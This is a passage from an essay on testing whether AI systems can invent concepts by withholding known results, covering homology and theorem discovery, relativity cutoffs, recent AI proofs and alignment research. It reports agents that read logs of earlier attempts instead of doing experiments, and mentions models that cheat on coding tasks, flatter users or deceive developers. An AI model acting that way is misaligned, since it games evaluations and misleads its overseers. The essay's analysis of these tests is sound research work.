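It is hard to judge how much credit AM deserves, because the published descriptions don't make clear how it worked. Haase gives a different account of how AM reached the primes, in which it found that some factorisations contain just two factors and then studied the numbers that have them. Ritchie and Hanna (1984) criticised the project for this lack of clarity, calling its techniques "somewhat obscure" despite its impressive performance.

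### Counting holes with algebra

*Discovering mathematical concepts through a multi-agent system* (Aggarwal, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a system can recover a harder concept, homology, which uses algebra to count the holes in a shape. It also measures how much each part of the system contributes.

Leonhard Euler conjectured in 1758 that every polyhedron satisfies V − E + F = 2, where V, E and F are its numbers of vertices, edges and faces. A cube gives 8 − 12 + 6 = 2, but a solid picture frame, which has a hole through it, gives 0. Mathematicians took more than a century to define holes precisely enough to correct the formula, and Henri Poincaré related the formula to homology in 1895.

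The algebra starts with a table, called a boundary matrix, of which edges end at which vertices. For a hollow triangle with corners a, b and c, the matrix is:

| | Edge ab | Edge bc | Edge ca |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| b | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| c | 0 | 1 | −1 |

Each column has −1 where the edge starts and 1 where it ends. The rank of a matrix is its number of independent columns. These three columns add up to zero, so any one of them follows from the other two, and the rank is 2. A second matrix relates faces to edges in the same way. If r₁ and r₂ are the ranks of the two matrices, then

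b₀ = V − r₁, the number of separate pieces

b₁ = E − r₁ − r₂, the number of independent loops that no set of faces fills in

b₂ = F − r₂, the number of enclosed spaces, for ordinary closed surfaces.

These are the Betti numbers. The hollow triangle has 3 − 2 = 1 piece and 3 − 2 − 0 = 1 hole. Filling it in adds a face and raises r₂ to 1, so the hole disappears.

| Shape | V | E | F | r₁ | r₂ | b₀ | b₁ | b₂ | V − E + F |
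|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hollow triangle | 3 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Filled triangle | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Surface of a tetrahedron | 4 | 6 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Ring-shaped surface (torus) | 7 | 21 | 14 | 6 | 13 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

In every row, V − E + F equals b₀ − b₁ + b₂. Writing out the second expression proves this in general, because the ranks cancel. The proof takes one line once someone has the definitions, so most of the difficulty lies in finding them.

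### What the agents found

Aggarwal and colleagues' program received a table describing many spheres and tori, each divided into triangles. The table listed the sizes, ranks and nullities (the number of columns minus the rank) of their boundary matrices, but not the Betti numbers or V − E + F.

The program has two agents. The first controls a symbolic regression program, which builds equations from the table and joins them into statements using "and", "not" and "implies". The second decides which surfaces count most when the regression program scores an equation. An automatic prover then tries to prove each statement from basic facts of linear algebra. The first agent earns a large reward for a proved statement that isn't trivial and a small one for a long statement. The second agent loses as much as the first gains from a proof.

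One of the proved statements, slightly rearranged, was

if E − r₁ − r₂ = 0, then V − E + F ≠ 0.

In topological language, a connected closed surface with b₁ = 0 can't have V − E + F = 0. This is weaker than Euler's formula, which gives the value 2. The researchers had also given the prover the assumptions b₀ = 1 and b₂ = 1. In a later run that included disconnected surfaces, they removed those assumptions, and the program proved a statement equivalent to "if V − E + F = b₂, then b₀ = b₁". That follows from the general relation, but a topologist would be unlikely to express the idea that way. The program never singled out b₁ as a concept or named it. The researchers recognised it in the statements, much as Lenat recognised numbers in AM's rows of Ts.

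To find out which parts of the system mattered, they removed each in turn and ran 15 test episodes with each version, using the spheres and tori.

| Version | Statements using V − E + F | Statements using b₁ | Proved statements using either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete system | 2.5% | 5.7% | 12.7% |
| No reward for proofs | 2.4% | 3.2% | 7.0% |
| No second agent | 2.4% | 4.6% | 5.9% |
| Random noise added to the proof score | 1.2% | 2.0% | 7.8% |
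| Regression with random settings | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Aggarwal and colleagues conclude that the interaction between conjecture and proof produces the concepts. The last column supports this, since the complete system's advantage over the version without proof rewards and the version without the second agent is too large to be chance variation between episodes. But those two versions used V − E + F about as often as the complete system. The regression that failed entirely had no training, no second agent and no reward for proofs, so its failure doesn't show which of these was essential. Even a system trained without a reward for proofs found both concepts.

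Feedback from the prover can also steer the system away from a good idea. In the run with disconnected surfaces, the program proposed b₀ = b₂, which is true of every closed surface with two distinct sides, including every surface in that dataset. The prover rejected it because it doesn't follow from linear algebra alone.

The choice of columns revealed much of the answer. Each surface has seven distinct measurements: V, E, F, two ranks and two nullities. There are 21 ways to pick two of them and subtract one from the other. Across all spheres and tori, only four of these differences take just one or two values, and three of the four are the Betti numbers. A simple program that listed every difference and kept the ones that barely change would find them immediately, although it couldn't explain why they matter. Euler had no such columns, and Aggarwal and colleagues acknowledge that describing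 shapes with this algebra was itself a breakthrough and that their experiment may not fully control for it.

The mathematician Michael Harris had proposed a harder version, in which a system receives Euclid's axioms and makes its own constructions until it perhaps rediscovers V − E + F. Aggarwal and colleagues consider his challenge essentially met, but their system didn't have to come up with the matrices.

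### Commercial language models on the same table

Aggarwal and colleagues also gave the table of spheres and tori to five commercial language models and asked each for an interesting formula. Each model had ten attempts at each of six prompts containing mild hints. Claude Fable 5.2 recognised homology in 12 of its 60 attempts, while Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.2 Pro and GPT-6.2 Astra never did. With a seventh prompt that suggested looking for "invariants of shape", Fable succeeded in all ten attempts, Opus 4.6 in three, Opus 4.8 and Astra in one each, and GPT-5.2 Pro in none.

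This is a poor result, because these models have all trained on textbook accounts of homology. That training also makes this a test of recognising a known concept rather than discovering one. Many of the failed answers contained correct mathematics. In a typical one, Astra described every row of the table exactly with a compact formula but didn't mention shapes.

The researchers also graded the language models more strictly than they graded their own system. Their system got credit for any statement that contained V − E + F, whereas a language model had to explain the connection to homology. They counted one answer to the seventh prompt as unsatisfactory even though Astra had written down V − E + F, connected it to Euler and noted that it was always 0 or 2.

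Another possible explanation for Fable's successes is that its training data described the experiment. Aggarwal and colleagues first published the experiment in March 2026, and they found that models trained after that could mostly describe it. Publishing a withholding test can therefore expose later models to its answer.

### Theorems from three axioms

Ota, Osa and Harada (2026), in *Self-Supervised Theorem Discovery in a Formal Axiomatic System*, supplied much less. Their program works in a Hilbert system, which has a few axioms and derives everything else from them. It uses three axioms, where → means "implies" and ¬ means "not":

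1. A → (B → A)
2. (A → (B → C)) → ((A → B) → (A → C))
3. (¬A → ¬B) → (B → A)

The only rule of inference, modus ponens, derives Y from X and X → Y. Even A → A takes five steps:

1. Axiom 1 gives A → ((B → A) → A).
2. Axiom 2 gives (A → ((B → A) → A)) → ((A → (B → A)) → (A → A)).
3. Modus ponens gives (A → (B → A)) → (A → A).
4. Axiom 1 gives A → (B → A).
5. Modus ponens gives A → A.

The program begins with random sequences of up to seven steps. If it aims for one theorem and reaches another, it keeps the second as a future goal and trains on the steps that led there. At the end of each round, it adds some of its theorems to a library, and can then use each as a single step. To choose them, it discards any theorem that is a special case of another, then gives priority to theorems that it has proved before but often fails to prove again. Six rounds produced a library of 38 theorems. The procedure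 does not refer to any theorem that people consider important.

The program found tens of thousands of theorems, including 9 of 30 problems from Stephen Kleene's 1952 logic textbook. GPT-5 proved 7 of the same problems, but the comparison means little because the difference is only two problems and the tests were different. GPT-5 had one attempt to prove each specific statement, whereas the program got credit for any textbook theorem that appeared in its collection.

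Better evidence that the discoveries are useful comes from giving the library to GPT-5, which then solved more of the problems. One of the library theorems it used is ¬A → (A → B), the familiar principle that anything follows from a contradiction. Another is

(A → (B → C)) → (D → ((A → B) → (A → C))),

which is just axiom 2 with an extra condition, D. It doesn't look worth stating, but GPT-5 needed it in a proof that it had failed to find without the library.

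This experiment probably has the cleanest barrier of any in this area, since the program had no mathematical text, no library and no list of targets. However, the mathematics is very simple. A computer can check any formula of this kind by trying every combination of true and false. The program also never defined a concept, so the experiment tests only whether a system can find useful statements. Ota and colleagues leave richer systems, such as set theory, to future work.

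### Missing from the library but not from the training text

Researchers who use a language model can't start from axioms alone, so some choose targets that are missing from Mathlib, the main library of the proof checker Lean. But Mathlib contains only what someone has translated into Lean and added, so the model may still have been trained on an ordinary paper that includes the theorem.

Kasaura, Onda and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering New Theorems via LLMs with In-Context Proof Learning in Lean*, show the difference clearly. They gave OpenAI's o3 model the definitions of three little-known kinds of set that are not in Mathlib, labelled P1, P2 and P3. One of them was the α-open set. The interior of a set is what remains after removing its edge points, and its closure is the set with all its edge points added. A set A is α-open if

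A ⊆ interior(closure(interior(A))).

The target was the theorem that the intersection of two α-open sets is also α-open. Olav Njåstad published it in 1965, so it could well have been in o3's training data. Hiding the name also does little to disguise the concept, because the definition is nearly as distinctive as the square-root factor in relativity.

Kasaura and colleagues therefore checked what o3 knew. They gave it the real name and definition and asked it 16 times to prove the theorem in English, and each time it wrongly replied that the theorem was false. It also failed in all 80 attempts to prove the theorem in Lean from the definitions alone. When it could first read theorems it had proved in earlier runs, it succeeded in 7 of 80 attempts. This is fairly good evidence that o3 didn't simply recall the proof, and much better than the theorem's absence from Mathlib.

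The experiment also shows the benefit of separating the statement of a theorem from its proof. In one arrangement, o3 wrote a statement and then tried up to 16 times to prove it. In the other, it wrote a statement and a proof together. o3 found the target in 5 of 20 runs with the first arrangement and in none with the second, although the second produced three times as many theorems. If each attempt at a difficult proof has a 2% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 16 independent attempts succeeds is about 28%. Easy theorems gain much less from repeated attempts, so the results include more of the difficult ones.

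Kasaura and colleagues left out GPT-5 because it did too well on these problems from the start. GPT-5 may reason better than o3 or have memorized more.

### Rewards and starting concepts that point to the target

In AM, a person wrote the rules for what was interesting. Tsoukalas, Saha and colleagues tried to have a computer learn such rules in *Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation* (2025). Their environment, FERMAT, builds new definitions from old ones with nine operations. One turns "y is x times z" into "there is some z for which y is x times z", which means that x divides y. Counting the numbers that divide n then gives the tau function, and the numbers for which tau equals 2 are the primes.

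A small language model, GPT-4o-mini, wrote short programs that scored how interesting each concept was, and FERMAT used the scores to decide what to develop next. The researchers kept the programs that helped FERMAT find the most items on a list of 180 concepts, conjectures and theorems from a number theory textbook. GPT-4o-mini then wrote variations on those programs. The table shows how many of the items FERMAT found in an average one-minute run.

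| Scoring method | Starting from zero and "next number" | Starting from basic arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Random choices | 4.7 | 4.4 |
| Best hand-written score | 8.2 | 8.6 |
| Programs by GPT-4o, without selection | 5.3 | 6.5 |
| Programs improved by selection | 9.6 to 10.2 | 22.4 to 24.0 |

Starting from the concepts of zero, "next number" and equality, the system recovered addition, multiplication, divisibility and the tau function. Starting from arithmetic, it also recovered powers and primes. It rarely found the conjectures on the list, and even at its best it recovered an average of only 13% of the items.

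The list is a serious source of hindsight because it contains the targets, and the researchers used it both to select the scoring programs and to test them. The unselected programs did only slightly better than chance, so most of the improvement came from this selection. A program selected this way might reflect something general about good mathematics, or just which operations lead to this textbook. To find out which, Tsoukalas and colleagues could select programs using half the list and test them on the other half, after removing closely related items. A stricter test would use a different branch of mathematics.

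The starting concepts also matter. Starting from arithmetic instead of zero more than doubled the score with the selected programs, but made almost no difference with random choices. Supplying divisibility gives a system much of what it needs to find primes, provided that it has a good way of choosing what to do next.

The same issue arises with programs that have no reward. *Generative Logic* (Sergeev, 2026) describes one that combines definitions into conjectures, discards those with counterexamples and tries to prove the rest. The program derives the basic laws of arithmetic and Gauss's formula for the sum 1 + 2 + … + n without anyone stating them first. But a configuration file determines which definitions and sentence patterns it may combine. For Gauss's formula, the starting concepts also include the number 2 and the function f(n) = n, which are both useful for writing the formula as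 2 × (1 + 2 + … + n) = n(n + 1).

For unique factorisation, Sergeev had to supply a list of conjectures, and the program worked out how to prove them and in what order. AM, by contrast, came up with the theorem itself but couldn't prove it.

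## When a rediscovery counts as an invention

In *The Creative Mind* (1990), the philosopher Margaret Boden distinguished ideas that are new to the person who has them from ideas that nobody has had before. A schoolchild who works out alone that there is no largest prime number has had a new idea in the first sense, even though Euclid proved it more than 2,000 years ago.

A withholding test can only show that an idea was new to the system, because the tester has to know the target in advance. That can still be good evidence of inventiveness. Alfred Russel Wallace gets credit for natural selection, although Charles Darwin had thought of it about 20 years earlier, because Wallace reached it independently. Having an idea second is no easier than having it first if the second person had no help.

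### Four premises, tested on general relativity

To get from "the system reached the target" to "the system invented it", a tester has to establish four things:

- The target was hidden from the system.
- The task did not point to it.
- The system understood what it produced.
- The success was not one lucky guess among many.

A 1911 cutoff, as in Hassabis's proposal, would exclude the final equations of general relativity, which Einstein presented in November 1915. But many of the theory's ideas were already known by 1911. In 1870 the mathematician William Clifford suggested that the motion of matter might be a change in the curvature of space. In 1907 Einstein realised that someone in free fall feels no gravity, and in 1911 he used this idea to predict that the Sun would bend passing starlight by 0.83 arcseconds (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree). A model with this cutoff that wrote "gravity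 is curved space" or "gravity bends light" might therefore be repeating its training text.

The amount of bending is a much better test. For light that just grazes the Sun, the two predictions are

from the equivalence of gravity and acceleration alone: 2GM/(c²R)

from general relativity: 4GM/(c²R),

where M and R are the Sun's mass and radius, G is Newton's gravitational constant and c is the speed of light. With modern figures, these come to 0.87 and 1.75 arcseconds. Einstein found the larger value only in November 1915, so a system with a 1911 cutoff that derived it would have gone well beyond its training text.

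Hiding the target concept during training isn't enough if the system can find it later. ARIA reports that in early runs of its invented worlds, agents sometimes tried to read the logs of previous attempts instead of working out the rules from new experiments.

The wording of the task can reveal as much as a leak. Zahavy lists seven requirements that Einstein had settled on for his theory by 1913, including that the laws should hold for accelerating observers, that gravitational energy should itself produce gravity, and that the equations should reduce to Newton's when gravity is weak. A prompt asking for equations that meet these requirements would give away years of Einstein's work. A fairer prompt would describe the conflict that physicists already recognised in 1911 between Newton's gravity, which acts instantly at any distance, and special relativity, which rules out any influence faster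 than light. Several physicists of the time worked on this problem and arrived at different theories, so stating it doesn't reveal the answer.

Understanding is harder to establish, because two people can write the same formula and mean different things by it. Poincaré had the equation for time as measured by a moving observer, but Zahavy notes that he called this time "fictitious", whereas Einstein took it to be ordinary time. A tester could ask the model whether a clock that goes on a journey will be behind one that stayed at home. But the test shouldn't demand full understanding, because that standard would have denied Planck credit for discovering the quantum. Balani and Panda (2026) point out in *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump* that he at first regarded it as a formal device for getting the right formula.

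A model could plausibly produce a phrase like "gravity is curved space" by luck, but luck is a very poor explanation for a derivation that, with no constants to adjust, gives a deflection of 1.75 arcseconds for starlight grazing the Sun and accounts for the 43 arcseconds per century of Mercury's precession that Newtonian gravity leaves unexplained.

Most discoveries can't be checked so precisely. In 2025 Google's AI co-scientist, a system that proposes research hypotheses, gave a team studying drug-resistant bacteria five hypotheses. The team had already confirmed one of them but not published it, so this was an accidental withholding test. In an online discussion started by the AI researcher Abram Demski, one commenter objected that one hypothesis is likely to sound like an answer you already know if there are enough of them. Another replied that five is not many, as long as nobody had picked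 them from a longer list. A third found that the team had apparently published a related finding and given it to the system, which would be a problem for the first two premises as well.

Reporting only the best attempt has a similar effect. ARIA does this on one of its benchmarks, with three runs per world. On another, it reports the variation across 50 attempts per model, which makes the role of luck much easier to judge.

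Even if all four premises hold, they establish a single invention. A general ability to invent would require successes on many targets.

### What near-simultaneous discovery implies

By November 1915, Einstein knew that the mathematician David Hilbert was racing to solve the same problem. Hilbert submitted a paper on it five days before Einstein presented the final equations, though historians dispute how much of them his first version contained. Hilbert had heard Einstein lecture that summer and started from Einstein's principles. This suggests that a very strong mathematician who had the principles could find most of the rest.

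When several people arrive at a result at about the same time, existing knowledge has usually brought it within reach. A system that derived general relativity from Einstein's principles would have done roughly what Hilbert was trying to do. That would be remarkable, but it wouldn't show that the system could have found the principles itself.

### Zahavy's argument that language models can't jump

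Zahavy thinks current language models could not have found them. His argument, published in January 2026, uses three kinds of inference described by the philosopher Charles Peirce. Deduction works out what follows from given premises, induction generalises from many cases, and abduction proposes something new that would explain a surprising fact.

Zahavy argues by elimination that Einstein reached general relativity through abduction. Induction can't explain it, because there was almost no data to generalise from. Experiments had shown that all bodies fall alike to about one part in a billion, and Newton's theory fitted nearly everything except Mercury's orbit, so a program that learns by reducing its prediction errors would have found hardly any to reduce. Deduction can't explain it either, because the theory's principles were new premises that did not follow from the old ones. In Zahavy's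 account, Einstein made the abductive step by imagining the physical sensations of a falling observer. Language models have only text, so Zahavy concludes that they are structurally incapable of this step, and he suggests that they need simulated worlds in which they can act.

The case against induction is fairly convincing for this example. The argument by elimination is less convincing when applied to language models, because showing that a discovery needed abduction doesn't show that models can't do it. Models routinely propose explanations for surprising facts. Zahavy accepts that the puzzles in ARC, an AI benchmark, already require a leap to the most plausible explanation from two to five examples. He thinks the puzzles leave out the bodily simulation, so his conclusion depends on whether that simulation is necessary or was just how Einstein happened to do it.

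The 1911 test would not settle this, because Zahavy's main example of a jump, the equivalence of gravity and acceleration, was in print by then, and he accepts that a model could plausibly do the deduction. The system would still have to come up with the idea of treating gravity as geometry, as Einstein did in 1912. A fairer test of Zahavy's argument would use a cutoff of 1906, after special relativity and before the equivalence idea.

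### The replies

One reply is that a physicist can reach general relativity without imagining falling observers. In *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump*, Balani and Panda summarise an argument by Yong Zheng-Xin, who points to a derivation that Richard Feynman developed decades after Einstein's. Feynman began with special relativity and quantum field theory, assumed that a massless particle of a certain type carries gravity, and derived Einstein's equations largely by deduction. This is good evidence that bodily imagination isn't logically necessary, but weaker evidence that someone could discover the theory this way, because Feynman already knew the equations he was trying to derive and used physics that nobody had in 1915.

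Farmer (2026) argues in *Abduction Without a Body?* that some abduction consists of recognising that two structures from different fields are the same. A good diagram can make the match visible, and using the diagram doesn't require a body. He describes a model that received a figure from a theory of gravitational waves. The model proposed, and then checked, that the theory's central mathematics is equivalent to a method astronomers use to map matter from distorted images of galaxies.

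Farmer offers this as a counterexample to the claim that abduction always needs a body, and says that it isn't evidence of general ability. That reading is right, because a single case is enough to refute a universal claim, provided that the figure and the prompt did not already suggest the match. Zahavy could reply that recognising an equivalence between two existing theories is different from proposing a new principle.

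Balani and Panda agree that embodiment isn't the missing ingredient, but they still think language models lack something. Their example is Planck, who needed no bodily thought experiment. They argue that he gave up a classical assumption because classical theory predicted infinite energy, an error too large to tolerate. A system can produce a genuinely new axiom, they propose, only if being wrong costs it something physically:

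∂(cost)/∂(error) > 0.

For a language model with fixed parameters, producing a wrong answer takes no more energy than producing a right one of the same length. In reported tests, a Llama model with 70 billion parameters solved every familiar problem but only 17% of the hardest ones, while the average uncertainty in its choice of words barely changed.

This argument has several weaknesses. The history doesn't fit very well, because Planck was trying to justify a formula that matched new measurements. The infinite energy wasn't called the "ultraviolet catastrophe" until 1911. The tests cover only three Llama models and GPT-4o-mini, all far behind current systems, and they measure uncertainty about words, not the ability to form hypotheses. An agent can also face consequences for its errors without any change in its energy use per word, such as having to keep working when a proof checker rejects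 its argument. Balani and Panda state two predictions that could refute their theory but don't test them.

Shi, Li and Hernández-Lobato (2026), in *When the Canonical Completion Is Wrong*, tried to measure part of the jump. In their simplest puzzle, the model has to describe a hidden set of objects. The data identifies one object, so the natural answer is that the set contains only that one. The researchers then add rules that exclude this answer. The set can contain at most three objects, and some operation must move at least one of them, leave the identified object in place, and undo itself when applied twice. Such an operation moves objects in pairs, so the set must contain exactly three: the identified object and two others that swap places.

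Without the extra rules, GPT-5.6 Luna Pro, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the natural answer in 106 of 108 trials. With the rules, they gave the correct alternative in 159 of 162. Leading models can therefore abandon the natural answer and construct something that isn't in the data. But Shi and colleagues supplied the rules and the form of the answer. Einstein had to work out for himself which rules a theory of gravity should obey, and the researchers leave that step for later work.

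### When a failure is misleading

A failed test doesn't prove that a system can't invent, either. The model may be too small, as GPT-1900 probably was, or it may need more time. In 1913 Einstein and Marcel Grossmann considered equations very close to the final ones of general relativity, but rejected them because they wrongly believed that the equations did not reduce to Newton's law when gravity is weak. Einstein then published a more complicated theory and defended it for two years, so he would have failed a test that ended in 1914.

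A system may also find a different theory that fits the evidence equally well. Lorentz's ether theory, for example, matched the evidence as well as special relativity did. Asimov Press' *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* recounts that many physicists, including Michelson, kept believing in the ether after his search for it failed.

Similarly, in 1913 the Finnish physicist Gunnar Nordström published a theory of gravity that was consistent with special relativity and in which all bodies fall alike. It got Mercury's orbit wrong, but so did Einstein's theory of that year. Nordström's theory also predicted that gravity doesn't bend light, which nobody could check until astronomers measured the bending during the 1919 eclipse. If a system with a 1911 cutoff proposed Nordström's theory, an LLM judge comparing it with the textbook would mark it wrong, although a physicist in 1914 would have had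 to take it seriously.

Shi and colleagues show the same problem in their puzzle. If the hidden set can contain up to four objects, two answers are correct, because a fourth object that never moves is also possible. The rules allow both answers, and only a later observation can rule one out. A fair test would therefore give credit for any theory that fits the evidence available at the time and makes new predictions. Testers could then supply the later measurements and see whether the system revises its theory.

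### Open problems as an alternative

Researchers can avoid much of this difficulty by giving the system a problem that nobody has solved. The table compares the two approaches.

| | Withholding test | Open problem |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty of a success | New to the system | New to history |
| Could the answer have leaked? | Yes, by many routes | Only from unpublished or overlooked work |
| Who wrote the question? | Someone who knows the answer | Someone who doesn't |
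| What does a failure show? | More, because people did find a solution | Less, because there may be no solution within reach |
| Can testers use it again? | Yes, if the barrier holds | No, once someone publishes the solution |

AI has progressed very quickly on open problems. In September 2025 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote, in a post quoted by Willison (2025), that AI could help a researcher get unstuck but "almost certainly can't write the whole research paper". In November 2026 an AI system proved a conjecture that Aaronson and Andris Ambainis had posed more than 15 years earlier.

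Their conjecture is about polynomials whose variables are all 1 or −1. Suppose such a polynomial has degree d, always lies between 0 and 1, and has variance ε, which measures how much its value varies. Then one variable must matter a good deal by itself:

largest influence ≥ (ε/d)^C,

where a variable's influence measures how much the value changes, on average, when that variable flips, and C is a fixed number. The chance that a quantum computer answers "yes" after reading its input T times is a polynomial of degree at most 2T. An ordinary computer can therefore keep reading the most influential variable until little uncertainty remains. It follows that, for yes-or-no questions on most inputs, a quantum computer can't manage with exponentially fewer readings than an ordinary one.

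The startup Physical Superintelligence ran a research system based on an unreleased Anthropic model, and the system found the proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture on the third day, according to The Quantum Insider's *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (November 2026). The proof checker Lean has verified the proof, and Aaronson wrote in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* that human experts have gone through it and understood it.

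Later that month, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree*. Like Prim's algorithm, theirs finds the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects a whole network. Since the 1990s, computer scientists had known a method whose average running time grows in proportion to the number of links, but it relies on random choices. The new algorithm's running time grows at the same rate without random choices. The three researchers wrote that its main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", using GPT-6.2 Astra, and that their own part was to verify, simplify and clarify them.

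Credit isn't always easy to assign. *Constant-Round Massively Parallel Algorithms for Approximate MSTs in Metric Spaces* (2026), another November paper on spanning trees, contains two theorems based on ideas that the researchers developed in discussions with GPT-6 Astra. The acknowledgement doesn't separate the model's ideas from the researchers' own.

### Which claims the new results settle

Language models have now clearly produced new insights in at least one area of science, contrary to the claim at issue in the discussion that Demski started. Nor must people always supply the main ideas. Zhao and colleagues concluded that language models have only a limited ability to invent foundational algorithms, but they based this on small models that had undergone unlearning. The spanning tree result shows that their conclusion can be badly wrong for a leading model.

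Models also don't just repeat what most experts believe. Wolf wanted tests of whether a model can challenge its own training data. In *Podcast about the Topic* (October 2026), Aaronson mentions OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which holds that a standard class of logic puzzles takes exponential time to solve in the worst case. Many researchers had accepted the hypothesis and built other results on it.

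It is much less clear whether AI systems have produced new concepts. People had already stated the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture and defined minimum spanning trees, so it was already clear what kind of answer to look for. Shalyt, Regev and colleagues (2026) make a similar point about physics in *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?*. They think AI cannot pose the right questions or invent the right principles in that field.

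Gangloff (2026), in *Assessing LLMs' mathematical abilities requires understanding the various mechanisms of mathematical creativity*, develops this into a reply to Zahavy, arguing that the jump isn't a single ability in mathematics. Turing turned an existing practice, a clerk following rules, into a mathematical object. Kolmogorov and Sinai borrowed entropy from physics to classify abstract systems. Galois invented a new kind of object, the group of an equation, to explain why some equations can't be solved in radicals. Other mathematicians have connected distant fields. Being good at one of these doesn't guarantee skill at the others.

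Gangloff thinks current systems mostly search for an example of a kind that people have already defined, such as a better construction or a counterexample. The spanning tree algorithm fits that description, since people had specified what it should do and how fast. The Aaronson–Ambainis result doesn't fit as well, because it is a claim about every polynomial of a certain type, which no single example could prove. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, the computer scientist Henry Yuen discusses OpenAI results from August 2026, including new circuit lower bounds. These also cover every case, since they show that no circuit below a certain size can do a particular task.

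The remaining version of Gangloff's claim is that no AI system has come up with a new kind of object that changes how people think about a field. He suggests testing this by looking for a concept that is usually short and that other people use to prove things they couldn't prove before, whereas a counterexample is usually long and specific to one problem. The test can only be applied afterwards. *Linear Single-Source Shortest Path, Almost* (2026) already cites the spanning tree algorithm, but a citation within days is not evidence that the algorithm contains a lasting concept. Gangloff calls his claim a bet that could lose, and it is too early to tell whether the autumn results disprove his claim.

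The results also don't address part of Zahavy's argument. Finding a difficult proof usually involves guessing a statement that would make the rest work. This is a form of abduction, so it is hard to maintain that language models can't do abduction at all. But a proof checker can confirm a theorem at once, whereas the measurement needed to test a new theory of physics may be years away. *The Socratic PAUSE* (2026) describes Zahavy's limit as still debated in the natural sciences, now that laboratories have confirmed selected predictions from Co-Scientist's hypotheses. Those hypotheses add to existing biology without replacing any of its basic principles.

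### A leakage dispute over a new finding

A finding that nobody seems to have made before can raise the same doubts about leakage as a rediscovery. On 23 September 2026, Anthropic announced in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* that its Claude agents had found a new enzyme system in DNA data "with only high-level direction from our scientists". CRISPR is a bacterial defence system that biologists first noticed as an unusual repeated pattern in DNA and later adapted for editing genes. Bassi (2026) reported in *Anthropic Says Its A.I. Discovered a New Enzyme System* that about 950 agents took part in the search and that nobody yet knew what the new system does.

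Within days, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a researcher connected with the University of Copenhagen, said the finding matched unpublished work by a team there, which had been sharing its research with Claude (The Irish Times, *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, 2026). Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team could not read them. *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (Hunt, 2026) reported that Mestre called the two results "essentially the same finding" but did not allege deliberate copying. He thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested.

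The two sides are therefore arguing over the first two premises, whether the answer was hidden and whether the task pointed to it. If Anthropic's account of its data is right, the conversations could not have given Claude the answer. But Anthropic's scientists could still have guided Claude by choosing a promising database or asking for a particular kind of repeat. Independent discovery is also quite plausible, since two groups looking for CRISPR-like patterns in similar DNA data might well notice the same one. In that case Claude's finding, like Wallace's, would be new to its discoverer but not to history.

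Anthropic could help settle the matter by publishing the full prompts and logs of the search. It could also repeat the search, with the same instructions, using a model whose training data ends before the Copenhagen team first shared its work. If that model also found the system, leakage from the conversations would be very unlikely to explain the result. Readers would still need the prompts to see how much the scientists had told the model to look for.

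## What these tests say about automating alignment research

Alignment research is the work of making AI systems behave as intended. It includes studying faults in today's models, such as flattering users or lying under pressure, as well as questions about systems that don't exist yet, such as how people could supervise an AI whose work they can no longer check.

Forecasters want to know how much alignment research AI could do, because AI is already speeding up the development of more capable models. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith worries that if safety work still depends on people, who are slow and scarce compared with AI, they won't have enough time to do it.

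Faster experiments would have a limited effect if people still had to supply the ideas. Suppose, for illustration, that choosing and interpreting experiments takes 30% of a project's time and running them takes 70%. Running them 100 times faster would make the whole project only about 3.3 times faster. The forecast *AI 2027*, quoted in *TastyBench*, similarly argues that without better choices of experiment, limits on hardware and waiting time would soon slow AI research down. *TastyBench* tests whether language models can predict which papers will gain citations fastest. The models did badly, though the benchmark's creators suspect that citations are a flawed measure of good research.

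### Work that people can check and work they can only argue about

Carlsmith sorts research by how people judge it. Some research has a number to improve, such as how often a model cheats on coding tasks. What he calls normal science may have no single number, but people can check ideas by experiment or proof. Much alignment research is like this. In one of his examples, researchers trained a model to write insecure code and found that it became misaligned much more broadly.

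In conceptual research, people can only think about an answer and argue over it. Carlsmith's main examples are philosophy, futurism and some political debates. His examples from alignment include work on what an agent is, on how future systems might go wrong, and on safety cases, which are arguments that a system is safe to use.

This classification doesn't depend on how much imagination an idea took. Carlsmith calls relativity a giant conceptual breakthrough, but it isn't conceptual research in his sense because people could check it with predictions and mathematics. The same is true of nearly every target used in withholding tests, since a tester needs an answer that people already agree on. A system that passed the 1911 test would have shown great originality in a field where others could check its work. It might be just as original in conceptual alignment research, but that would be much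 harder to establish.

How much this matters depends on how much conceptual work alignment needs. Carlsmith assumes building a safe superintelligence will take a lot of it. But he is cautiously optimistic that people can rely mainly on experiments to build an AI that matches the best human alignment researchers, and that such an AI could then help with the rest. Some conceptual questions also become testable. For example, researchers could once only theorise about AI systems that deceive their developers, but they can now run experiments on models that do.

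### Guessing the missing experiments in alignment papers

The closest thing to a withholding test for alignment research appeared online in August 2026. The experimenters had Claude Opus 4.8 divide four alignment papers from that year into claims. They showed a model each paper's main claim, hid the others, and asked what other experiments the full paper would contain. One of the papers, *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026), found that text about misbehaving AI systems in a model's training data can make the model more likely to misbehave. The experimenters hid nine other claims from that paper.

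Each model could make up to 64 proposals, each stating what to change, what to measure and what the result would establish. Opus 4.8 judged whether any proposal matched a hidden experiment. A match had to vary the same thing at the same level of detail, but didn't have to predict the right result. The experimenters tested seven models and ran each test four times. The table gives the average number of claims that four of the models recovered with 64 proposals. It also gives the number that at least one of the models recovered in any run.

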